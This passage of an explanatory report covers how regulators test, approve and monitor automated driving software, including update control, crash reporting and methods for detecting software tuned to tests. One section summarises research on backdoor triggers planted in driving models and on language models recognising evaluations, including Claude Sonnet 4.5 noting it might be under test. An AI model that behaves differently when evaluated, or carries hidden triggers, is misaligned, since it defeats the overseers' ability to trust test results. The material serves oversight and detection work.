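The one-off software is the more serious part of green's account. CarExpert's *Why Tesla modified cars just prior to lab based crash tests* explains that green had obtained computers removed from wrecked Teslas, and that recordings on them matched Euro NCAP's public footage of its crash tests. Computers from a Model X and a Model 3 that Euro NCAP crashed in 2019 held development software that green could not find on any customer's car. Some units from the same source were also set up to give Tesla staff easier remote access than they had to production cars.

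Software can change the result of an automatic braking test, which counts towards the same overall rating as a crash test. It can't improve the result of the crash test itself, in which the car does not move under its own power.

Euro NCAP lets manufacturers update the test cars until testing begins, but the cars tested must be the same as those in production when the rating appears, about three months later. Euro NCAP picks its cars at random from a group that Tesla offers, and Tesla does not know which car will be used for which test. Tesla runs its own trials to improve its score, freezes the software shortly before the official tests, and sends that version to the test cars and to customers at about the same time.

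Euro NCAP matched the dates of Tesla's updates for three models to this sequence. Matching dates do not establish that the contents matched. For the contents, Euro NCAP relied on Tesla's assurance that the safety-related parts had reached customers.

A stronger check would compare a digital fingerprint of the test car's software with one from a customer's car. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. Williams hoped to publish the tested software versions, which would be a step towards this. Identical software could still be written to behave differently on the track, so tests at undisclosed places would also be needed.

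A rating programme can only withhold its stars, whereas the EU's general ban on strategies that alter test performance has legal force.

### A pedestrian in reflective strips

Official tests cover a narrow range of situations, and a system can do well in them without handling much else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, dresses its standard test dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In its earlier rating of pedestrian braking at night, the Subaru Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the Honda CR-V earned "advanced" (Carrier Management, 2025). The institute had not rated the Mazda CX-5 at night.

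In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) then tested 2023 versions of all three cars with an adult-sized mannequin in different clothes. Each car approached the mannequin at 40 km/h in the dark, with the crossing unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level recommended by the US federal government. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of trials and the Mazda in 88 per cent.

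| Mannequin's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unlit crossing, low beams | Did not slow | Slowed by 30% |
| Black, unlit crossing, high beams | Slowed by 40% | Slowed by 68% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | Did not slow | Did not slow |
| Reflective jacket | Did not slow | Better than with black at 0 and 10 lux, worse at 20 lux |
| White | Did not slow unlit; did best with street lighting | Slowed less as lighting increased |

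The Forester stopped completely in all but one trial. Its collision rate was 2 per cent, which implies roughly 50 trials. Equipment already on sale could therefore brake reliably for these mannequins. The two other cars did worst when the strips were arranged like those on road workers' clothing.

These results do not show that Honda and Mazda tuned their cars to the standard dummy. The Honda also failed to slow for plain black clothing with its low beams on. Kidd suspects that the moving strips confused the sensors, and the paper does not settle whether the hardware was inadequate or the detection software too brittle. Whatever the cause, the "Advanced" rating described performance with one style of clothing, and a buyer could not have known how little it implied about performance with another.

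Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The institute's ratings now emphasise night-time performance, and carmakers have been working to improve it in response.

### A surprise test on a Chinese motorway

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi, owned by ByteDance, and the state broadcaster CCTV tested the driver-assistance systems of 36 cars in 15 staged accident scenarios. They closed a real highway for the motorway scenarios. Most cars did badly. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five of the six motorway scenarios, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

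The number of crashes is uncertain. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216, but ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports only 183 motorway runs. The figure of 216 may instead be the number of runs there would have been if all 36 cars had attempted all six scenarios.

The results caused an argument in China, some of it political. Huawei's car alliance put the word "test" in quotation marks and declined to comment, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). Even Tesla, the winner, said rankings were relative and temporary. According to Bridging News, Dongchedi replied that its results applied only to the scenarios tested and did not measure overall ability.

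That concession is fair, because 183 runs shared among 36 cars gave each car about one attempt at each scenario, so luck could easily decide a pass. The organisers also did not run the same cars through an official test for comparison, so the failures cannot show that the cars behave differently when tested. They do suggest that unfamiliar situations reveal weaknesses that buyers would not see in a maker's demonstrations. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, pointed out that his cars had done best without local training data, which is at least some evidence that they had not been tuned to these roads.

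China's first mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). Makers will then have an official standard to tune their software for, so surprise tests like Dongchedi's will become more useful as a check.

### Favoured drivers

Developers can also tune driving software for particular people. In July 2024 Business Insider reported that Tesla staff who labelled training footage had given priority to drives by Musk and by well-known drivers such as YouTube reviewers. The report relied on interviews with anonymous current and former Tesla employees, and Tesla did not respond to a request for comment.

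If they are right, cars would have driven better on the routes that appeared most often in online reviews. Any customer on the same road would get the same improvement, so this would not be test recognition. But a viewer deciding whether to trust the system would see an unrepresentative sample of its driving. An authority that lets a company choose the route for a demonstration has the same problem.

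### Dependence that nobody wrote

A neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numerical values, can come to rely on incidental features of its training examples, as the invented braking system relied on pale concrete. Test-track footage has many such features, including mannequins with a fixed stride, the platform under their feet and the absence of other traffic. Simulated images may have overly clean edges and no dirt on the lens. A network trained heavily on such material could brake more readily when these features are present, and its maker might never find out.

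Networks are very good at picking up marks of this kind. In 2024 Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained one to identify which of three large photograph collections a picture came from. All three contained varied images from the internet. The network was right about 85 per cent of the time on pictures it had not seen before, while guessing would have been right a third of the time. Telling a test track from a high street should be much easier. However, their network was trained to identify the source, and a braking network would learn to do so only if the distinction helped it during training.

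Andrea Stocco and colleagues compared small self-driving model cars with simulated versions of them and found that many test results carried over, but some failures appeared in only one of the two settings. If a system has been trained and tested in the same simulator, good results there may therefore be a poor guide to how it drives on the street.

Other researchers have planted triggers in driving models to study the danger. These models behave normally until a chosen everyday object comes into view, and then do something unsafe. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of input-output testing will reveal. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, hide test recognition in a network far more thoroughly than Volkswagen hid its corridors. These results show what is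 possible, and none of them concerns a product on sale.

An investigator is unlikely to find either kind of dependence by searching the code and has to look for it by experiment. It pays to vary the place and the target separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stops for the standard mannequin in 19 of 20 runs on the track:

| | Standard mannequin | Differently dressed mannequin |
|---|---|---|
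| Official track | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Closed public street | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Here the car's braking depends on the mannequin's appearance and hardly at all on the place. If the score for the standard mannequin on the street had also been about 12, the car would have braked well only for the standard mannequin on the track. That would be much more suspicious, although a network trained mainly on track footage could learn it by accident. An investigator can use the experiment to find out what the braking depends on, but would need the training records and the company's correspondence to learn whether anyone intended it.

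### Language models that recognise evaluations

Some newer driving models are built on large language models. Waymo's research model EMMA, for example, is based on Google's Gemini. Language models can often recognise an evaluation. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several of them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that if one of each kind is picked at random, the model rates the evaluation as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92, and developers have since replaced the models in the study with more capable ones. In its own safety tests later that year, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in about 13 per cent of transcripts that it might be under test. Suppressing the model's internal signs of this suspicion sometimes made its behaviour worse, which suggests that recognising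 a test can affect what a model does as well as what it writes. It is unknown how much of this carries over to driving. The experiments used text, which contains many clues such as artificial wording, whereas a driving model mostly receives camera images and chooses a path. A driving model built on a language model may inherit the ability to tell a staged scene from a real one, but it would drive differently only if its training had somehow connected that ability to its driving. Nobody seems to have shown this in a car, and an investigator can look for it with the same experiment on places and targets, without establishing what the model recognises.

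## Approving driving software and controlling its updates

An authority that wants to vary the place and the target in its tests before a driving system goes on sale needs the legal power to choose its own scenarios. It also needs to know that customers will get the software it tested. The first international rules for automated driving systems are relevant to both needs. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two parallel versions.

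UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. If one party approves a vehicle, the others accept it without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

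### When the rules take effect

News reports gave different dates for the rules' entry into force. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reposted UN News article, said it was expected in roughly a month. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules told the news agency AFP that they would enter into force in January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. The one-month figure can apply only to the global technical regulation. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links the figure to that regulation and adds that each country must still make its own rules before enforcement can begin.

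An approval certifies the vehicle, but each country's traffic law determines whether the vehicle may drive without a human, so neither date is when driverless cars become legal.

### The parts of an approval

When a manufacturer seeks approval for a system that drives on motorways, an assessor from the approval authority or its technical service audits the company's safety management system before examining the car. The audit covers how the company identifies hazards, who is accountable for decisions, how it controls its suppliers and how it responds to problems after sale. A company that cannot establish who authorised a software change should fail the audit, even if its cars drive well.

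The assessor then examines the tools used for testing. Manufacturers rely heavily on simulation because they can't stage a million near-collisions with real cars, so they have to show that the simulator is credible. One way is to drive the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track and compare the results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft rules even covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. Those qualifications matter because the amount of noise these people add to a simulated camera image can affect whether the simulated car detects a pedestrian.

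The manufacturer also tests real cars. On a track, it can stage rare and dangerous events and repeat them. Road tests show how the system handles ordinary traffic, which nobody can repeat exactly.

The safety case combines these results into claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer might claim that its car will not hit a stationary lorry beyond a bend. It would argue that the car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The evidence might be 20,000 simulated bends, 60 track runs and measurements from the road. Someone independent of the developers has to review the case, but according to the Alliance the draft did not specify whether that person must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff.

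The assessor reads the safety case and looks for situations it does not cover, such as bends in heavy rain or a lorry without lights. The assessor can ask for more evidence or run confirmatory tests.

The Alliance commented on the January 2026 draft. The final edits mostly changed numbering and wording, but some changed the fallback requirements and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

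### Evidence instead of a fixed test

The UN rules rely less on fixed pass/fail tests than on evidence from the manufacturer, and the EU had moved in this direction earlier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, supplements its tests with documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are complex. In an early French contribution to the UN work, IRT SystemX (2020) proposed combining standardised tests with tests designed for the particular system.

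The Alliance objects on carmakers' behalf that nobody has defined how many scenarios are enough, so a manufacturer faces an endless number of possible tests. It also argues that nobody can yet measure whether a car drives as well as a competent and careful human. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agrees that this benchmark needs objective criteria, though mainly so that regulators can check what manufacturers claim. Both arguments are reasonable, but a dishonest manufacturer could tune its software to any published measure.

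Volkswagen's software depended on a published test cycle, and the new rules don't set a test that is as easy to recognise. The risk is now that the evidence will be misleading. Volkswagen had to deceive a laboratory's instruments with a real car, but a manufacturer that runs most of the tests itself could leave out the bad runs, or choose scenarios that its system handles well, without writing any code to recognise a test. An auditor can look for this by asking for the complete log of runs and examining a random sample.

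Checking the simulator against the track also fails to show whether the software behaves differently on the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car starts braking 60 metres from a stopped lorry in the simulator, 58 metres away on the track and 35 metres away on the road. The simulator looks credible because its result is within two metres of the track result, and only the road measurement reveals the later braking. Software that recognised both as tests would produce this pattern, and so might a network trained mostly on simulated and track footage.

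### What the assessor may change

Confirmatory tests give the assessor the best chance to put the software in situations its developer did not anticipate. The Alliance points out that the draft let each country decide whether to run them and did not precisely define the scenarios. This makes it harder to tune software to the tests, though carmakers see it as a defect.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on choosing test scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice would depend on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the tests could be virtual. SAE, a standards organisation for engineers, suggested that the assessor could request scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary those already tested. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE wanted the assessor to tell the manufacturer about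 these scenarios and agree on protocols for them. This makes sense for safety on a test track, but it also gives the manufacturer time to prepare for the tests.

Under another SAE proposal, confirmatory tests would check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would catch invented results, but if the manufacturer had tuned its software to the test scenarios, an assessor who repeated them exactly would get the same misleadingly good results. The drafters sent the World Forum's November 2026 session a guidance document that will partly determine how much freedom assessors have in practice.

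An assessor should not assume that the UN rules expressly ban software from recognizing tests, because neither the UN News (2026) summary nor the Alliance's objections to the testing clauses mention such a ban. In the EU, the general type-approval law already bans strategies that alter test performance. Elsewhere, the assessor could argue that if a car behaves differently on the road, its test results are not evidence about the product on sale and so do not support the safety case.

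The rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems after deployment. The UN News summary does not mention a duty to compare the monitoring data with the approval test results scenario by scenario, so an authority that wants this comparison may have to ask for it.

Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 may also go unchecked. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

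### Tying the approval to the software

An approval is of little use if the manufacturer can freely replace the software afterwards. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates under the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer must hold a certificate for its update process and renew the certificate at least every three years. Before each update, it has to assess and record whether the change affects any approved system. Changes to configuration values count as updates even if the program code stays the same.

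The regulation links software to an approval through a software identification number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation under which the authority approved the system. Automated lane keeping, approved under Regulation No. 157, has an R157SWIN, and an automated driving system would similarly have an R185SWIN. One RXSWIN can represent software in a dozen control units. The manufacturer keeps a register that lists, for each RXSWIN, every software version involved and data for checking the software's integrity, such as a digital fingerprint. An inspector can read the RXSWIN or the software versions through a standard connection in the car.

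Two cars with the same number can run different software, because the manufacturer has to change the number only if a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new one. The car also reports its own number. Regulation No. 156 requires protection against unauthorised changes to it, but that does little against a manufacturer that controls both the number and the software. An assessor who is suspicious should compute the fingerprint from a copy of the car's memory and compare it with the register.

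Under UN regulations, the manufacturer must normally notify the authority of any modification to the approved type. The authority can then accept the change, ask for more tests, extend the approval or require a new one. Most updates to driving behaviour fall somewhere between a new radio menu, which clearly does not concern the driving system, and an extension from motorways to city streets, which clearly does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the matters to address in May 2026.

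### An update in April

Suppose that in March 2027 an authority approves version 4.0 of an automated system for motorway driving, which keeps the car two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Customers complain that other drivers keep cutting into the gap, so in April the manufacturer sends out version 4.1, which shortens the gap to 1.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, the distance falls from 56 to 39 metres.

On most days nobody would come to harm. But suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The automated car reacts after half a second and can brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared, because it is heavily loaded and its tyres are worn. It therefore needs about 45 metres more than the other vehicle to stop. With version 4.0 it stops 11 metres short of the vehicle ahead, but with version 4.1 it hits that vehicle at about 26 km/h.

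The manufacturer knows about the change and has the first duty to act. It should record that the update affects the approved driving system and notify the authority before releasing it. The authority would want new evidence for every claim in the safety case that depends on the gap, especially those about hard braking. If the authority extends the approval, version 4.1 gets a new identification number.

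If the manufacturer classifies the update as a minor improvement in comfort, the number stays the same and no notice arrives. Somebody else then has to discover the change:

| Who might notice | What they can compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority that granted the approval | The update register with the approved version | Finds the change if it audits the register, because the fingerprints differ |
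| An authority in another country | The car's identification number with the certificate | Finds nothing, because the number is the same |
| A vehicle inspection centre | The same two numbers | Finds nothing |
| An independent tester | Following distance in March and in April | Finds the change in one drive, if somebody measured the car in March |
| The owner | The notes that come with the update | Finds the change if the notes mention it |

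Much therefore depends on the authority that grants the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that only receive approved vehicles, and the United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to the granting authority. A manufacturer could look for the country with the least demanding auditors, and every other party to the agreement would have to accept the result.

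The older rule for automated lane keeping requires that investigators be able to tell which software was present when the car recorded an event. After a crash, they could use this to establish whether version 4.0 or 4.1 was driving.

### Updates to learned software

In the example, the manufacturer changed one value and knew what the effect would be. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of values at once and may unintentionally change the following distance. The fingerprint will be completely different whether the effect on driving is large or negligible, so the assessor can learn from it only that the software has changed.

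In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities should regulate AI in vehicles by auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one advantage is that manufacturers would not need re-approval each time they update a model. Authorities would therefore not have to process many applications from companies that retrain every few weeks. But they would rely on the manufacturer to notice if a retrained model drives worse, and even a manufacturer with a good process could miss this. An authority could reduce the risk by keeping a private set of recorded traffic scenes and running each new version on them. It would have to replace the scenes regularly, because a manufacturer could gradually learn what they contain.

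Japan has asked the drafters to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. In its paper, Japan mentions poor reproducibility and the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident. Poor reproducibility also makes it harder to prove that a car recognises tests, because an assessor has to know how much the car's behaviour varies between identical runs to interpret a difference between track and road.

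### China

Chinese authorities are more directly involved in each update. Since April 2022, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has required manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with it before releasing them. Updates that do not affect approved characteristics can go ahead after filing, but those involving automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system drives without constant human supervision, need the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and tied them more closely to recalls. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026.

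In the April example, a Chinese manufacturer could not decide alone that the shorter following distance was a matter of comfort. It would have to submit the update and wait. It could still describe the change misleadingly, so the ministry would need to test the new version or inspect its contents to be sure.

China is also writing mandatory standards for automated driving systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

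### The United States

Under American self-certification, the manufacturer in the April example could release version 4.1 without asking anyone for approval. If the shorter gap turned out to create an unreasonable risk, NHTSA could seek a recall.

The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but the Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to review safety cases before sale. It adds that no country can currently assess them in the depth the draft called for. If that is true, Regulation No. 185 may face the same problem, because European approvals will depend on this ability. Consumer Reports, by contrast, worries that American manufacturers will write safety cases that nobody independent reads.

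NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases and on testing methods. It opened the subject for comment on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

States control access to their roads, and their rules differ widely. California requires one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. Carrying paying passengers also requires permission from the state's utilities commission. Texas introduced an authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles that rests largely on the company's own written statements. State permits generally concern where and under what conditions a car may operate, so changing the car to follow at a shorter distance might not require a new permit. But a state can suspend a permit quickly, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, and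 a company can't do business there without one.

### A procedure for suspected tuning

An assessor who suspects that a manufacturer has tuned its system to the test can take four steps without access to the training data or proof of intent.

1. **Verify the version.** The assessor reads the identification number and software versions on the test car and on a customer's car, then compares fingerprints computed from both memories. Regulation No. 156 provides for reading the number, and EU authorities can demand the software they need. A private tester can read the number too, but may need legal advice before copying the memory.

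2. **Randomise the scenarios.** The assessor and the manufacturer agree in advance on safe ranges, such as seven speeds, five kinds of clothing for the mannequin, six places and two levels of light. That makes 420 combinations. On the morning of the test, the assessor draws 30 by lot, and publishes the list afterwards so that others can repeat the runs. Authorities can do this under Regulation No. 185 if their country uses confirmatory testing. The EU's 2022 rules also have sections headed "Test parameter variation" and "System modifications for testing purposes", as the contents of European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) show.

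3. **Test on public roads without notice.** The assessor should measure something that varies continuously, such as following distance, because rare failures would take hundreds of encounters. If the gap normally varies by about 0.2 seconds between runs, five runs on the track and five on the road should reveal a difference of 0.6 seconds. European market surveillance authorities and NHTSA can test cars this way, and so can private testers wherever customers may use the system. Nobody may stage a dangerous situation in live traffic, so emergency braking needs a closed street and the road authority's consent.

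4. **Repeat with production cars bought anonymously.** NHTSA already buys cars from ordinary dealers for its compliance tests. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 allows authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity, and private organisations can simply go to a dealer. The car's data connection may still show the manufacturer that it has arrived at a test track, so some runs should use cars borrowed from owners, on streets where they normally drive. Robotaxis are rarely for sale. An assessor can book rides instead, through the accounts of people with no visible link to the authority, so that the company cannot pick them out as Uber did with Greyball.

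If the software fingerprints differ, the manufacturer has an update problem, and the assessor should ask why the test car had software that customers' cars did not. If the fingerprints match but the cars brake later or follow more closely on the street, the software depends on something about the test. The assessor can then change the place, the target and the data connection one at a time to find the cause.

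## Monitoring driving software after deployment

Software that recognises a test still has to drive in ordinary traffic afterwards, and an automated car can record the software's behaviour there. According to The Korea Herald, the new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems continuously and cars to store safety-relevant data. The number of private robotaxis in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000.

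An authority learns of a dangerous pattern in a car's driving only if the car records it or a bystander sees it. Somebody then has to recognise it as a problem and report it, and the authority needs the power to obtain the details and order a remedy.

### What the vehicle records

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lists 17 kinds of event that the driving system must record while it is active. They include switching on and off, collisions, failures, the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, and messages to and from a remote operator. For each event, the car stores the reason, the date, its position, the time to within a second and the software version. It has to keep details of ordinary lane changes only if they happen in the 30 seconds before a more serious event, such as a collision.

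When the memory is full, new events overwrite the oldest ones. Investigators must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, and in passenger cars the data must survive a severe crash.

The equivalent under UN Regulation No. 185 is the data storage system for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* places the requirements for this system in an annex to the regulation. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the system records time-stamped events, such as leaving the operational design domain. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores continuous measurements of the car's motion and information from its sensors. Unlike a list of events, these measurements can show when the car began to brake.

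The sampling rate matters for this purpose because a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres between readings taken twice a second, but less than 3 metres between readings taken ten times a second. The same drafting group has been revising the rules for event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash and are already common in conventional cars. It chose the higher rate despite carmakers' complaints about the burden.

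Neither kind of record would directly reveal the April update in the earlier example, which shortened the following distance on motorways from 2 seconds to 1.4. The EU's list has no entry for following distance. The UN's continuous measurements might include it, but only for the moments around a trigger. The drafters are still discussing whether near misses should count as triggers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they first want to clarify what a near miss is and how recording it would improve safety.

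### What the manufacturer looks for

A large fleet produces far more data than engineers can review, so a manufacturer has to choose which moments the cars send back for analysis. Hard braking, a collision or a call for remote help are obvious choices. But a car that fails to detect a stop sign can drive past it without any of these events. The manufacturer may miss the error unless it compares the car's path with a map or has people review ordinary trips.

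EU law requires manufacturers to have processes for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, including as sensors wear and new traffic situations arise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* requires manufacturers to make arrangements with every organisation involved in deploying the system. A taxi operator may hold the passenger complaints and the remote assistants' logs, so the manufacturer needs access to both.

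Guidance on the UN rules is meant to connect monitoring with analysis, reporting and software updates. The Commission removed the word "expected" from a proposed explanation of this process so that the text would not imply an obligation (GlobalAutoRegs). The drafters are also working on how to turn events on the road into new test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs). In September 2026 their parent body set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios (session report, GlobalAutoRegs). If the task force succeeds, an authority in one country could test for a weakness that drivers first noticed in another.

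### What the manufacturer must report

The EU regulation sets three deadlines:

- **Without delay:** safety-critical occurrences. The regulation defines a critical occurrence as a collision with the system engaged in which somebody needs medical help, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds "a certain threshold", which it does not specify.
- **Within one month:** problems that the manufacturer has to remedy, including driving outside the operational design domain, failing to reach a safe stop when necessary, and changes made to fix a significant new safety problem.
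- **Every year:** a wider list that adds communication failures, misuse, tampering, maintenance problems and remote operators' involvement in major failures. The manufacturer gives these figures per hour or per kilometre.

The annual report must also show that the manufacturer has found "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before the system went on sale. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a check for software that behaves differently when tested. But the manufacturer makes the comparison itself and does not have to make it scenario by scenario.

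The Commission's 2026 amendment leaves these reporting duties unchanged. It mainly lets manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, which drives at no more than 30 km/h. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 new registrations per type each year in the EU, so the reports will cover small fleets for now.

Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving but not driver assistance, and nobody has to report under it until it enters into force. The accompanying guidance contains thresholds for critical occurrences and templates for short-term and periodic reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but it creates no new obligations.

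Some of the proposed guidance leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal for buses and lorries, whose crash recorder rules give no representative change of speed that marks a serious collision. Manufacturers could set their own threshold but would not have to, so two bus makers might report different crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace a list of maintenance problems that manufacturers are "expected" to report with a list of examples. A cyber security proposal in the same document would leave less discretion, because it would have manufacturers report any threat to a safety-relevant control unit, even if nobody has yet compromised the unit.

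In the United States, NHTSA has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers both automated driving and driver assistance. The June 2025 amendment gives companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. These include any that kill somebody, send somebody to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or deploy an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

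The American order counts a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, while the EU's definition requires it to be engaged at the time of the collision. Read literally, the EU definition would exclude a crash in which the software switched itself off a second earlier, although the car's record would still show when it switched off.

Congress had not passed a general law on automated driving by early 2026. NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may include chapters on data monitoring and on remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

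California has long required companies testing automated cars to report every collision within ten days and, once a year, how often the system disengaged or the safety driver took over. Companies disliked the annual count because a cautious driver who takes over early makes the software look worse. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing it with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule until July 2026, when a separate state law took effect that lets them send the company a notice.

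Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the powers but leaves most of the reporting details to later regulations. It requires the minister to monitor how automated vehicles perform in general and publish a yearly report. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

In China, a mandatory standard for data recorders, GB 44497, has applied to new types of automated vehicle since 1 January 2026. National rules for road trials, which date from 2021, require a company to report within 24 hours any crash that kills or seriously injures somebody or destroys a vehicle. Test vehicles must also transmit their position, speed and driving mode live. An authority that receives such data can calculate its own indicators without waiting for the company to decide that something went wrong.

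| Regime | Events reported | Deadline | Near misses | Data public | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, expected in force January 2027 | Critical occurrences and a wider list of safety problems | Short-term and periodic reports | Recording still under discussion | No general publication scheme; guidance addresses confidentiality | Through national approval authorities |
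| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in 2026 | Serious crashes, driving outside the domain, failures, misuse and others | Without delay, one month or one year | Included in the definitions, but with no entry of their own in the reporting list | No duty to publish; authorities share reports | May demand the data behind a report; can test cars on the market |
| US Standing General Order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes only | Five days or monthly | No | Yes, but companies can have some details withheld | NHTSA can demand documents and data and inspect vehicles |
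| California, existing test rules and 2025 proposals | Collisions and disengagements; proposals add system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking | Ten days for collisions; periodic for the rest | Hard braking, under the proposals | Collision and disengagement reports are public | Through permit conditions and requests for information |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | For later regulations to specify | For later regulations to specify | For later regulations to specify | Yearly report on general performance | Can demand information and search premises; independent incident inspectors |
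| China, 2021 rules for road trials | Crashes with death, serious injury or a destroyed vehicle | 24 hours, with an analysis later | No separate reports, but live driving data | No | Local authorities supervise trials; the market regulator investigates defects |

### What an authority can demand and order

A report seldom contains enough detail to explain an event, so an authority usually has to ask for more. In the EU, approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can request the data a manufacturer used to prepare its report. The manufacturer is also supposed to tell the approving authority about any processing of the data beforehand. This matters because a filter that removes "false alarms" could remove the pattern an investigator is looking for.

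The wording covers supporting data "used to elaborate" the reports, so a manufacturer could argue that it excludes recordings the manufacturer never analysed. An authority could then use its general powers under the type-approval law.

If the authority finds a serious risk, it can require the manufacturer to correct the vehicles, restrict or stop their sale, or recall them. The authority that approved the system can also withdraw its approval. NHTSA did not issue a permit, so it has none to suspend, but it can open a defect investigation and order a recall if the company does not act voluntarily. The company can challenge that order in court.

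California can suspend permits, as it did with Cruise. Its 2025 proposals would add milder measures, such as limits on the number of cars, their speed or where they drive. These would help when the evidence is incomplete, because an authority that might hesitate for weeks to stop a whole fleet could keep the cars away from schools the same afternoon.

The British Act lets the minister suspend, change or withdraw an authorisation, fine a company and order it to compensate people. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. In China, the market regulator can order recalls.

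Many remedies for automated cars are software updates. A company can install one across its fleet within days, but an authority still has to find out whether the update works.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop and wait when a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo going around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and along its other side.

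Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there. This might explain why the car moved off, but it then drove past the side of the bus that had the stop sign.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media coverage of the video. The car had not hit anything, so Waymo did not have to report the event under the Standing General Order.

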